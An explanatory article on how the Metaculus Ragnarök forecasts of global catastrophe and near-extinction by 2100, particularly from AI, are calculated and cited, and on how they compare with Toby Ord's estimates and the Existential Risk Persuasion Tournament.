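# How the Metaculus Ragnarök forecasts have been cited in discussion of AI risk

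## What are the Ragnarök forecasts, and how does a quotable number come out of them?

The Ragnarök series, named after the end of the world in Norse myth, is a set of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether a global catastrophe will happen by 2100, what will cause it and how much of humanity will be left. Tamay Besiroglu, who posts as Tamay, opened the first question in October 2018. People have cited the results outside the site, often as a single percentage for AI. Somebody calculated that percentage by multiplying the answers to several questions; no forecaster entered it directly. It therefore depends on the day they calculated it and which of the site's two aggregates they used.

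The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus. According to the site's *FAQ*, each user enters a probability, the site combines the entries into one number, and every forecaster gets a score for their track record once the outcome is clear. Unlike on a prediction market, users don't bet against each other. The Ragnarök questions run until 2100, so unless a catastrophe happens first, nobody will get a score on them for more than seventy years.

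Besiroglu introduced the set in an overview, *Ragnarök Question Series* (15 October 2018), and published an updated summary of results in *Ragnarök series* (15 October 2019). In early 2021 he was reporting on five possible causes: nuclear war, engineered pathogens, AI, climate change or geoengineering, and nanotechnology. By June 2022 he had added natural pandemics and a catch-all for "other risks".

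### The definitions

In the series, a global catastrophe is a fall of at least 10% in the human population within any period of five years or less. With about eight billion people alive, that means a loss of at least 800 million or so. Near-extinction, according to Tamay Besiroglu's *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2021), requires an event that first cuts the population by at least 10% within five years, and then by at least 95% within 25 years. A slow decline from low birth rates would not count as either.

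A near-extinction event that reduced the population by 95% would still leave around 400 million people, so a forecaster can consistently think such an event fairly likely and total extinction very unlikely.

### Two aggregates

Visitors to an open Metaculus question see the community prediction. To calculate it, Metaculus keeps only each user's latest forecast, gives newer forecasts more weight, and takes the median, the value with half the weight on either side. A few extreme forecasts can't move the median very far. Forecasts can be years old and still count, because by default Metaculus withdraws a forecast only after a tenth of the question's lifetime has passed, which is about eight years on a question that runs for 81 years.

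The Metaculus prediction was a more elaborate aggregate. It gave more weight to users with better track records and corrected for habitual overconfidence or underconfidence. When many strong forecasters agreed, it also "extremized" the result, pushing it closer to 0% or 100%. For years most people could not see it on an open question. In May 2021 a Metaculus employee explained in a comment under Besiroglu's post that users had to reach a certain level and then spend "tachyons", the site's play currency, to unlock it. Metaculus deprecated this aggregate in November 2024, and past values now appear only in its Aggregation Explorer tool.

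The choice between the Metaculus prediction and the community prediction makes little difference on ordinary questions but a large one on the Ragnarök questions. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score (a measure of squared error, where lower is better) of 0.107 for the Metaculus prediction and 0.108 for the community prediction. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?*, put the implied probability of a population loss above 95% by 2100, from all causes, at 12.16% using the community prediction and 3.66% using the Metaculus prediction. The post cites a 2023 survey of AI experts, so it dates from that year or later, and its 3.66% equals the sum of the near-extinction rows in a table that Besiroglu published in September 2023.

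Part of the gap may come from extremizing, which makes small probabilities smaller. Anyone who reports only what "Metaculus forecasters think" about near-extinction omits this threefold difference.

### Multiplying the answers

No question in the series covers the chance of an AI catastrophe outright. Forecasters answer three separate questions: whether a global catastrophe will happen by 2100; whether, if one does, an "artificial intelligence failure-mode" will be the cause; and whether, if AI causes a catastrophe, the loss will reach 95%. The second and third are conditional, so a forecaster has to imagine that the catastrophe has already happened and answer from there. The numbers people quote are implied probabilities:

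P(AI catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause, given a catastrophe)

P(AI near-extinction) = P(AI catastrophe) × P(at least 95% loss, given an AI catastrophe)

Late October 2025 is the most recent time for which all three community predictions are available. The prediction on the opening question, Besiroglu's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), was 35%, from 413 forecasters. The same page listed the severity question for AI at 30%, from 304 forecasters. The question on AI as the cause was at 27%, from 433 forecasters, in a list of similar questions beside one by the user lbiii (2024). Together, these figures imply a probability of 0.35 × 0.27, or about 9.5%, for an AI catastrophe and 0.35 × 0.27 × 0.30, or about 2.8%, for AI near-extinction.

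By June 2026, the forecast on the cause question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* had fallen to 25%, with 468 forecasters. Combining this newer value with the October figures for the other inputs gives about 8.8% and 2.6%, though the dates are eight months apart.

The same calculation gives a very different result with figures from a year earlier. In October 2024, the page on AI severity in Besiroglu's *Ragnarök Question Series* showed all three community predictions: 30% for any catastrophe, 37% for AI as the cause and 68% for a loss of at least 95%.

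| Date of the inputs (community predictions) | Any catastrophe | AI as cause | At least 95% loss | Implied AI catastrophe | Implied AI near-extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 11.1% | 7.5% |
| Late October 2025 | 35% | 27% | 30% | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| October 2025, with the cause from June 2026 | 35% | 25% | 30% | 8.8% | 2.6% |

The quotable number comes from multiplying the medians of three questions, each answered by a different group of people. More people answered the question about AI as the cause than the one about whether any catastrophe would happen, and far fewer answered the one about severity. The product therefore may not match any forecaster's own estimate.

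It need not be the middle opinion either. Suppose three people forecast the first two questions. Ann gives 5% and 5%, Ben 30% and 80%, and Carla 60% and 35%. Multiplying each person's answers gives probabilities of an AI catastrophe of 0.25%, 24% and 21%, with a median of 21%. But the medians of the separate answers are 30% and 35%, which multiply to 10.5%, half as much. This happens when people who expect a catastrophe also tend to expect AI to cause it, which is a plausible combination of views.

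The forecasts are skewed enough that the choice between median and mean also affects the result. In autumn 2024, the 347 forecasters on Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* had a median of 30% and a mean of 36.1%. In September 2024, the *Ragnarök Question Series* page on AI as the cause showed a median of 35% and a mean of 40.2%. Multiplying the medians gives an implied probability of an AI catastrophe of 10.5%, while multiplying the means gives 14.5%.

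### Adding up the causes

Besiroglu did a fuller version of the calculation himself in *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, an essay on Metaculus. He wrote it in late 2021 at the earliest, since he mentions forecasts gathered over three years. He used the Metaculus prediction throughout. It gave an 18% chance of a global catastrophe this century, and he used the other questions to derive a 3.67% chance of near-extinction from any cause.

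To get there, he multiplied the 18% by the chance that a given cause is responsible and by the chance that it then removes 95% of the population. He did this for each cause and added up the results. Adding is strictly correct only if the near-extinction events are mutually exclusive. If two can happen in the same future, the sum counts that future twice and comes out too high.

So he tried again on the assumption that the events are independent. In that case one multiplies together the chances of escaping each of them and subtracts the product from one:

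P(near-extinction) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where each p is the near-extinction probability for one cause. This gave 3.64%. The two answers are so close because the individual probabilities are small. AI accounted for about 2.6 percentage points of the total and everything else for about 1.1, and the chance of two independent events of that size both happening is 2.6% of 1.1%, or roughly 0.03%. That is the whole difference.

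Besiroglu guessed that 3.67% was nearer the truth, because catastrophes probably make each other more likely, as when a nuclear war leads to biological warfare. This seems to be the wrong way round. If each cause keeps the probability that forecasters gave it, and disasters tend to come together, then more of them fall in the same futures and the chance of getting at least one goes down, to below 3.64%. It can't go down very far. As he pointed out, the total can't be less than the largest single part, the 2.6% for AI, so the sum overstates the implied risk by about one percentage point at most. The choice of aggregate does much more damage than that. (His doubts about whether forecasting skill reaches as far as 2100 are a separate matter from the arithmetic.)

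### Three versions of one post

The easiest place to find a ready-made figure is Besiroglu's post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. He published it on 10 February 2021 and has since replaced the numbers twice, but all three versions use the Metaculus prediction. The original table is still available in an audio transcript by the Nonlinear Library, a project that turns forum posts into recordings.

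| Version of the post | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI near-extinction by 2100 | Second figure divided by the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 3.99% | 1.88% | 47% |
| 19 June 2022 | 3.06% | 1.56% | 51% |
| 24 September 2023 | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% |

Someone who cited the post in 2022 and someone who cited it in late 2023 would give figures that differ by a factor of two, though both linked to the same page. The difference comes from the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe happening at all, which doubled between 2022 and 2023. The severity forecast, calculated by division in the last column, barely changed. The 2.6% for AI in Besiroglu's essay comes from the same aggregate but matches none of the three versions.

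The current version of the post is also an unreliable record of its own history. Besiroglu gives the June 2022 table as the estimates "when I first posted this", but he had first posted it sixteen months earlier, with different numbers. He later updated the tables but not all of the surrounding text. The text still puts the total chance of near-extinction at about 1.9%, which matches the June 2022 table, whose rows add up to 1.87%. The rows of the September 2023 table, just above that sentence, add up to 3.66%.

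Other sentences are also out of date. Besiroglu writes that AI is at least five times more likely to cause near-extinction than all other risks combined. That was right in June 2022, but on the September 2023 figures it is more than twelve times more likely. He also writes that nuclear war and engineered pathogens are the most likely causes of a major catastrophe. That was true of the February 2021 table, which put each at 4.18%, but of neither of the two later tables.

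The text also gives a total of about 17% for any catastrophe, supposedly calculated by treating the causes as independent. But combining the rows of the two tables now in the post gives about 9% for June 2022 and 12% for September 2023. The 17% may have come from the direct question about any catastrophe, which stood at 18% in his essay.

The forecasts for the separate causes have never matched the answers to that direct question very well. In May 2021, the causes in the post added up to about 14%, the community prediction for any catastrophe was 24%, and the Metaculus prediction was in between. As one commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* noted, two catastrophes with different causes could both happen by 2100, so the probabilities for each cause need not add up to the probability of any catastrophe, even if every forecaster is consistent.

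### How far the inputs have moved

Now that the Metaculus prediction is out of use, most people have to rely on the community prediction. Its forecast for any catastrophe rose from 24% in May 2021 to 30% in autumn 2024 and 35% in August 2025, and was still 35% that October. Meanwhile, the chance that AI would be the cause of such a catastrophe fell. It was 35% with 368 forecasters in September 2024 and reached 37% in October. A later copy of Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) shows 30% with 384 forecasters, before the 27% and 25% used in the worked example. These changes partly cancel, which is why the implied probability of an AI catastrophe has stayed near 10%.

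The severity question has been much less stable. Saved copies of it are hard to put in order, because the date on which somebody stored a page can be well after the date of the number on it. The count of forecasters is a better clock, since it mostly goes up:

- 226 forecasters: 68% (October 2024)
- 241 forecasters: 45%
- 304 forecasters: 30% (late October 2025)

Only fifteen more people joined between the first and second of these. Some existing forecasters may also have revised their answers, and the weighting favours recent entries. The amount of disagreement probably matters too. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* page showed a range of 13% to 86% beside the 45% for the severity question, which opened in 2019. When forecasts are spread that widely, a small change in who is counted can move the median a lot. If nothing else had changed since October 2024, the drop from 68% to 45% would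 have lowered the implied probability of AI near-extinction from 7.5% to 5%.

The fall was not steady either. Besiroglu's page for the question on any catastrophe showed AI severity at 22% in August 2025 and back at 30% by late October. With the other two inputs held at their October values, that rise increases the implied probability of AI near-extinction by a third, from 2.1% to 2.8%.

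## Who has quoted the forecasts, and for what purpose?

In April 2020 Michael Aird, a researcher who posts as MichaelA, started a public spreadsheet of every numerical estimate of existential risk he could find. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction or a collapse with no recovery. An early copy of the spreadsheet links to the Ragnarök forecasts but doesn't include their figures.

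When Michael Aird announced his *Database of existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020), he bet that most of his readers had already seen the results of an informal 2008 survey of risk researchers, in which the median estimate was a 19% chance of human extinction before 2100. Only 13 people seem to have taken part, yet Aird thought the survey had plausibly influenced a lot of people, and he believed it had played a role in his own change of career. He expected the estimates that the philosopher Toby Ord had just published in *The Precipice* to have a similar influence, perhaps for another dozen years.

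Aird worried about anchoring, because people who know only one number tend to stay close to it. He hoped that a long list of estimates would "throw anchors in many directions", so their effects would partly cancel out. He also put a blank version of the spreadsheet near the top of his post, for readers who wanted to write down their own estimates before seeing anyone else's.

He had plenty of doubts about the numbers. Many were quick guesses, it was often unclear what they estimated, and most of the people who made them already worried about the subject. He still thought they were probably better than words like "plausible". The hope that the anchors will cancel out is harder to defend, because Aird warns on the front sheet that many of the estimators had probably seen each other's figures. In that case, some of the anchors pull in the same direction.

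### What the database took from Metaculus

Aird converted all the estimates into percentages to make them comparable, and kept the original wording in brackets where it differed. He didn't adjust them for differences in time period or outcome. An estimate for the next five centuries can appear a few rows from one for the period to 2100, and some rows are about extinction while others are about existential catastrophe more broadly. He put conditional estimates on a second sheet and less extreme outcomes on a third.

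A copy of Aird's (2020) spreadsheet from 20 May 2020 has only one row of Metaculus forecasts, on whether there will be "zero living humans on planet earth" on 1 January 2100. It gives a median of 1% and a mean of 8%, both from 3 July 2019. This is not a Ragnarök question, because it requires everybody to be dead, whatever the cause. Aird noted that he had not properly read the source and that the estimate also appears in the appendix to an article by Beard and colleagues. He took many of his figures from that appendix, probably including this one.

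The Ragnarök series appears in Aird's database only as a link on the third sheet, under "Other relevant sources". Aird explained that he hadn't spent much time on that sheet because the outcomes on it were further from his main concern and estimates of them were easier to find. That is a fair reason for leaving out the series' forecast of a 10% fall in population, but a weaker one for leaving out its near-extinction forecast, which is much closer to what he was collecting. Aird also mentioned the link in a comment under Tamay's forum post, saying that his database "includes a link to these Metaculus forecasts".

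The omission matters because the two sets of forecasts give very different impressions. The 2019 Ragnarök results implied a 9.2% chance, on the community prediction, that more than 95% of people would die by 2100. The database gave a Metaculus median of 1% for human extinction. Both can be right because they describe different outcomes, but a hurried reader could easily take either as Metaculus's forecast for the end of the world.

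### How 1% became 8%

The mean in Aird's one Metaculus row is far above the median, most likely because a minority gave very high answers. If ninety forecasters say 1% and ten say 71%, the median is 1% and the mean is 8%. Some people who reuse the row quote the median and others quote the mean.

The May 2020 copy has some extra columns, perhaps the work of whoever copied it, which convert each estimate of total risk into a risk per century:

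P(century) = 1 − (1 − p)^(100/n)

Here p is the original estimate and n is the number of years it covers. The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year. The copier used the median, so 1% over 80 years became 1.25% per century. Using the mean would have given 9.9%.

The copy then averages eight such figures and arrives at 18.2% per century. Using 8% for Metaculus would have raised the average only to 19.3%, but the choice matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what Metaculus users thought. The average is also a strange number, because one of the eight estimates is about whether present civilisation survives and another may not be about extinction at all.

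Metaforecast, a search tool that gathers forecasts from many sites, also took in Aird's database. It needs a single probability for each entry, and for this row it stored 8%. The description underneath still gives both the median and the mean, so a careful reader can work out what happened. A program that reads only the probability field can't. Other entries from the same database fared worse:

| Estimate in Aird's database | Probability stored in Metaforecast |
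|---|---|
| Metaculus users: human extinction by 2100, median 1%, mean 8% | 8% |
| Ben Garfinkel: existential catastrophe from AI in the next century, 0.1–1% | 5.5% |
| Paul Christiano: share of the future's expected value lost through failure to align AI, about 10% | 1% |
| Jaan Tallinn: existential catastrophe this century, 33–50% | 4,150% |

Garfinkel and Christiano are AI researchers, and Tallinn is an investor who funds work on existential risk. Somebody evidently took the midpoint of each of the two ranges and then put the decimal point in the wrong place. The midpoint of Garfinkel's range is 0.55%, a tenth of the stored figure. Tallinn's entry includes a probability of minus 4,050% that no catastrophe happens, which is obviously an error, but 8% for human extinction looks reasonable enough that someone could quote it by accident.

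Aird partly anticipated this in May 2021, when he commented that if he wrote the post again he would discuss "hedge drift", the tendency for caveats to disappear as people repeat a claim. He thought his database could encourage it by drawing attention to the numbers and away from the wording around them. The problem with the Metaforecast entry is slightly different, because the caveats survived but the headline number changed.

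The database reached people outside the forum. In February 2021 Risto Uuk, who was working on a project about existential risks for a think tank at the Estonian parliament, told Aird that he had found a couple of new sources in it, which he did not name. By the end of that year Aird often saw people cite or recommend the database.

### A starting point for one's own estimate

The database may also have helped prompt a use of the Ragnarök figures themselves. In early September 2020 the user amandango commented under MichaelA's post that the spreadsheet showed the need for more consistent questions, so that people's predictions could be compared. Later that month the research organisation Ought was running a thread on LessWrong, a rationality and AI forum, in which each participant drew a probability curve for an existential catastrophe between then and 2120. By 26 September there were eight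 predictions, and the average probability of a catastrophe before 2120 was 19.3%.

One participant built a curve from Metaculus community predictions, starting with the 2019 results of the series. Those results put the chance of losing more than 95% of humanity at 9.2%, with AI accounting for 7.3 percentage points. The participant wanted to estimate the chance of everyone dying, so they lowered these numbers, assuming 6% for AI, 1% for nuclear war and 0.4% for biological risks. They then used other Metaculus forecasts to spread the AI and nuclear risks over the years.

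The participant used their own judgement to go from 95% dead to 100% dead. They noted that the community gave AI a 9.7% chance of killing at least 10% of people and a 7.5% chance of killing more than 95%, slightly higher than the 7.3% in the original answer. Forecasters therefore seemed to think that an AI catastrophe would have a 77% chance of killing more than 95% of people. The drop between the two thresholds was much larger for nuclear war and pandemics. The participant extended the pattern for AI and supposed that most events that kill 95% of people would also kill the rest.

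The extrapolation to 6% was reasonable in 2020, but it depends on a number that has since fallen. The equivalent community prediction was 68% in October 2024 and 30% a year later. The Metaculus prediction gave the extrapolation weaker support even a few months after the thread. In Besiroglu's table of February 2021, which used that prediction, only 47% of the risk of an AI catastrophe was a risk of near-extinction. With a severity of 30%, the forecasts no longer suggest that an AI catastrophe would nearly always bring near-extinction, so the extrapolation loses most of its support.

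The participant also knew that a separate Metaculus question put the chance of extinction at 2%, but set that forecast aside because it seemed hard to reconcile with a 7% chance of AI killing more than 95% of people. The two forecasts are consistent if at most about 27% of those AI disasters kill everybody, whereas the participant had assumed 82%. Forecasters could have given both answers if they expected some people in remote places to survive.

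The participant warned that nobody should take the answer as "the 'Metaculus' forecast". Another user pointed out that extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. The participant agreed, and added that AI could destroy humanity's potential without killing anyone, which the series would not count at all. Someone else in the thread had started from Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 and lowered it a little, as Aird had predicted people would.

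### The basis of a calculation

A later LessWrong post, probably from early 2025, included the Ragnarök questions in a survey of forecasts about AI disasters, from incidents that kill a hundred people up to extinction. The forecasts for smaller disasters came mostly from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. For a disaster that kills at least 10% of humanity, the author multiplied two Metaculus community predictions, 33% for any catastrophe by 2100 and 40% for AI as the cause, to get 13.2%. This is higher than any of the implied probabilities calculated above for October 2024 and later, mainly because of the 40% forecast for AI as the cause.

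The author added that the uncertainty was very high and, unusually, gave the spread behind each median:

| Question | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any global catastrophe by 2100 | 14% | 33% | 52% |
| AI as the cause, if one happens | 15% | 40% | 75% |
| At least 95% loss, if AI is the cause | 15% | 50% | 87.5% |

Multiplying the two lower quartiles for an AI catastrophe gives 2.1%, and multiplying the two upper quartiles gives 39%. These are not the quartiles of the product, because people who gave low or high forecasts on one question did not necessarily do so on the other. Still, the range is so wide that the ".2" in 13.2% means little. The author did not do the last multiplication, which would have given 6.6% for AI near-extinction.

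The post ends by suggesting that such forecasts can be useful even if nobody trusts their level, because a significant change implies that something important has happened. For instance, if the forecast fell because a treaty was signed, that might show the treaty was worthwhile. This approach could work for an active question, but it is risky for the Ragnarök question on severity. A reader might take that forecast's steep fall after October 2024 as a sign of progress in AI safety, when it might only reflect a change in who was answering.

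The author closes by asking whether anyone would board a plane with a 1 in 50 chance of crashing. That 2% comes from another Metaculus question, about AI reducing the population to below 5,000, so the argument doesn't depend on the 13.2%.

### Inputs to models

Others have used the forecasts in models of the far future. One such model, an online calculator, estimates the chance that humanity eventually spreads to other stars, allowing for several collapses and recoveries. Its developer based one set of inputs "loosely" on Metaculus forecasts from 4 March 2024. Those forecasts included 36% on the opening Ragnarök question, as well as a 2% chance of extinction and a 70% chance of a lasting settlement away from Earth, both by 2100.

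The Ragnarök forecast fits the calculator only loosely, which is hard to avoid. The calculator requires the probability that civilisation falls back to an industrial or pre-industrial level of technology, while the Ragnarök question is about how many people die. A tenth of humanity could die with most technology intact. The date of the forecast also matters, because it was down to 30% that autumn. The developer was highly sceptical of single estimates for events with almost no data behind them, and built the tool so that other people could enter their own estimates.

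In a student project, *STAT 165 Final Project*, Bobick and Mackin (2024) tried to forecast when the number of people on Earth will fall to 400 million or below. They listed everything that might cause this, gave each cause a probability per century, and ran a simulation with random draws a thousand times. They drew on the Ragnarök series for ideas for the list of causes and as a precedent for assuming that somebody will be able to count the survivors.

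They took no probabilities from the Ragnarök series. One reason they gave was that the series doesn't consider events as severe as theirs. This is mistaken, because its questions about near-extinction, which would leave about 400 million people, use practically the same threshold. Their better reason was that most of the series stops at 2100, and they wanted to look millions of years ahead.

For AI they turned to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with specialists and with superforecasters, generalists who have a proven record on short-range questions. Bobick and Mackin gave 80% of the weight to a superforecaster figure of 0.38% and 20% to what they took for an expert figure, 2.13%:

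0.8 × 0.38% + 0.2 × 2.13% = 0.73%

The 2.13% appears to be the superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people, so the formula probably contains no expert opinion. The plan was then to divide the result by ten, on the grounds that people overestimate risks they don't understand. But the simulation uses 0.7% per century, so the division was never applied.

The choice of source made a large difference. The community predictions in October 2024 implied a 7.5% chance of near-extinction from AI by 2100, about ten times the figure the students used, and Besiroglu's table from September 2023 gives 3.39%. Bobick and Mackin report an interval for the date of the collapse from the year 232,600 to about the year 34.8 million. If AI had a 7.5% chance per century of causing the collapse, about a quarter of the simulations would end by 2400, and an ordinary 80% or 95% interval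 would start within the next few centuries.

### Figures for a general audience

An essay on Metaculus' own site explains the series to people who don't follow forecasting by comparing a global catastrophe with COVID-19. According to the essay, a global catastrophe as the series defines it would kill at least 40 times as many people as the pandemic did, based on the death toll from *The Economist*.

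It also gives a 66% chance that, if there is a catastrophe this century, it will come from AI, an engineered pandemic or nuclear war. People quoting this figure can easily leave out the condition. Besiroglu used the Metaculus prediction to put the chance of any catastrophe at 18%, which would make the overall chance of one from these three causes about 12%.

The XPT is easier to talk about than Ragnarök because its participants forecast the chance of extinction directly. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a podcast interview with one of the tournament's researchers, the host Luisa Rodriguez gave the main result in one sentence: superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and experts put it at 6%. Karger had just warned that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events properly. A speaker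 who wanted to give a similar figure for AI from Ragnarök would have to multiply three forecasts and then explain which aggregate they came from.

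## How do the numbers compare with Ord's estimates and with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament?

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and the chance of one from "unaligned artificial intelligence" at 1 in 10. He gave engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each. Ord cautioned that these estimates are not completely objective. He meant them to show the right order of magnitude, and wrote that each could easily be three times higher or lower, which for AI gives a range of roughly 3% to 30%.

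From June to October 2022, the XPT had 169 participants make forecasts and argue with each other. A forum post by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and Bridget Williams lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. FRI's post with Rose Hadshar on the AI results reverses these numbers, but this must be a mistake, because its own table lists 88 superforecasters on the AI questions.

### How the tournament worked

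The XPT had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. Later they joined teams, discussed their forecasts, and wrote up the best case for the team's median and the arguments for a higher or lower figure. FRI gave prizes for good explanations.

The organisers had the same scoring problem as Metaculus. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030. Each participant gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the most accurate of these predictions scored best.

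Suppose Dana thinks AI has an 8% chance of causing extinction, but guesses that superforecasters will say 0.5% and experts 4%. She scores well if those two guesses are close, however far her own 8% is from everyone else's. The method rewards knowing other people's opinions, which helps with forecasting only if the people who know them also tend to be right about the world. Hadshar reports some evidence of this for short-range questions, but it's unclear whether it holds for long-range ones.

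The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%, but only about 30 AI experts answered these questions.

The participants with the best reciprocal scores were less worried. Among the top fifth, the median forecast for AI extinction was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though there were only five such experts. Part of this probably comes from the scoring itself. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, and that mistake lowers a reciprocal score whether or not the worry is justified. Accuracy on short-range questions doesn't settle the matter either, since it had almost no correlation with long-range views in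 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

A survey that FRI ran after the tournament came close to testing whether superforecasters gave low numbers simply because they didn't expect powerful AI this century. It asked people to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour. With that assumption, the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with the 0.225% that the same people had given for AI extinction without it. The AI experts went from 2% to 6%. The experts' number was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it, so most of the disagreement must have been about something other than whether powerful AI would arrive.

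### What each number counts

| Forecast | What has to happen | Survivors, starting from 8 billion | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragnarök, global catastrophe | The population falls by at least 10% within five years | At most 7.2 billion | 2100 |
| XPT, catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | About 7.2 billion or fewer | 2100 |
| Ragnarök, near-extinction | A global catastrophe, with a loss of at least 95% within 25 years | At most 400 million | 2100 |
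| XPT, extinction | Everyone dies, or fewer than 5,000 people remain | Fewer than 5,000 | 2100 |
| Ord, existential catastrophe | Humanity permanently loses its long-term potential | Any number | 2120 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, though the XPT counts deaths and the series counts the net fall in population. In a disaster spread over five years, births would offset some of the deaths, so the series' threshold is slightly harder to reach.

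Comparing near-extinction in the series with extinction in the XPT is much less fair. A near-extinction can leave about 400 million people alive, which is 80,000 times the XPT's limit of 5,000 for extinction. Nearly every XPT extinction would also be a near-extinction, but many near-extinctions would leave far more than 5,000 people alive, so the same person should give the series' question a higher probability. XPT participants took the low threshold into account. Some argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, and one team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara.

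A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The superforecasters' extinction forecast for AI was 18% of their catastrophe forecast (0.38 divided by 2.13). In June 2022, the series implied a 3.06% chance of an AI catastrophe on the Metaculus prediction. Applying the superforecasters' 18% to that gives about 0.55% for extinction, not far above their own 0.38%. The series' near-extinction figure at the time was 1.56%, four times the superforecasters' extinction figure, so most of that gap could come from the definitions. (This assumes that Metaculus users would have agreed with superforecasters about how often an AI catastrophe kills nearly everyone, which nobody asked them.)

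Ord's definition differs from the series' in both directions. His estimate goes up because he includes a permanent dystopia in which billions of people are still alive, and because he allows twenty more years. It goes down because he leaves out any collapse from which humanity recovers, even one that kills 95% of people. The extra years are the only part of this that is easy to adjust for. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over a hundred years becomes about 8% over eighty:

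1 − (1 − 0.10)^(80/100) ≈ 8.1%

For AI, Ord's inclusion of broader outcomes probably matters more than his exclusion of recoverable collapses, since an AI could take control permanently without killing most people. If so, a person should give a higher number for Ord's question than for near-extinction in the series. It is clearer that Ord's question should get a higher number than the XPT's, because almost any event that leaves fewer than 5,000 people would count as an existential catastrophe for Ord. He also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power to AI systems as further threats, but doesn't clearly say whether his 10% estimate includes them.

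### FRI's comparison

FRI's own comparison, in the table in Hadshar's post, lists Metaculus at 3.99% for an AI catastrophe and 1.9% for near-extinction, with Ord's 10% in the same row as the 1.9%. According to the footnotes, Ord's definition is broader than the XPT's, and the Metaculus figures are for population losses of more than 10% and more than 95%, respectively. The footnotes don't give the date of the Metaculus figures or the aggregate used.

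Both numbers match the first version of Tamay Besiroglu's forum post, from February 2021. He had replaced them by the time FRI published its report in July 2023. Perhaps someone at FRI noted them down while preparing the tournament and nobody checked them again.

Here are all three versions of his figures, which use the Metaculus prediction, next to the others:

| Source of the forecast for AI | Date | Catastrophe | Most severe outcome asked about |
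|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2.13% | 0.38% (extinction) |
| Ragnarök | June 2022 | 3.06% | 1.56% (near-extinction) |
| Ragnarök, as used by FRI | February 2021 | 3.99% | 1.88% (near-extinction) |
| Ragnarök | September 2023 | 6.16% | 3.39% (near-extinction) |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | 12% | 3% (extinction) |
| Ord | 2020 | not given | 10% (existential catastrophe) |

The June 2022 figures are the best match for the XPT because they date from the month the tournament began. Using them wouldn't have changed the order, with Metaculus between the superforecasters and the AI experts in both columns. The September 2023 figures would have put Metaculus above the AI experts in the last column, at 3.39% against 3%. But the experts' figure is for extinction and the Metaculus figure is for a 95% loss of population, so the difference doesn't show that Metaculus users had become more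 worried than the experts. In the catastrophe column, where the definitions nearly agree, the Metaculus figure was still about half the experts'.

The forecasts were also made at different times, which makes them harder to compare. XPT participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By September 2023, Metaculus users had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the probability of an AI catastrophe implied by their forecasts had doubled, but nobody knows what the XPT medians would have been by then.

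The choice of aggregate matters at least as much as the date. The community predictions from late October 2025 imply a 9.5% chance of an AI catastrophe, much closer to the experts' 12% than to the superforecasters' 2.13%. A writer can therefore get a Metaculus figure close to either group's by choosing a date and an aggregate.

The other entries in FRI's table differ even more in what they count. The catastrophe row includes an estimate of about 14% by Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on power-seeking AI. His threshold is roughly a trillion dollars of damage, with no minimum number of deaths. Entries in the AI extinction row range from 0.0005%, attributed to Fodor, to Ord's 10%, which is 20,000 times higher.

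### AI's share of the total

Comparing the ratios between risks also helps, because some people are more pessimistic in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that XPT participants who gave high forecasts for AI tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks too. Dividing one risk by another removes some of that pessimism and shows which dangers a forecaster considers worst.

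| Source | AI's share of the most severe risk | AI risk divided by nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ragnarök, February 2021 | 80% | 6 |
| Ragnarök, September 2023 | 93% | 57 |
| Ord, 2020 | 60% | 100 |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 38% or 81% | 5 |

The superforecasters' answers give two figures for AI's share of extinction risk because the medians for individual risks don't sum to the median for total risk. FRI asked about total extinction risk separately, and the median answer was 1%. AI's 0.38% is 38% of that, but 81% of the 0.47% you get by adding the medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters. The rest of the 1% isn't necessarily a forecast of some other danger, because a median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest answers are. A few people who are very worried about one risk and a few who are very worried about another can raise the median for the total without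 raising it for either risk.

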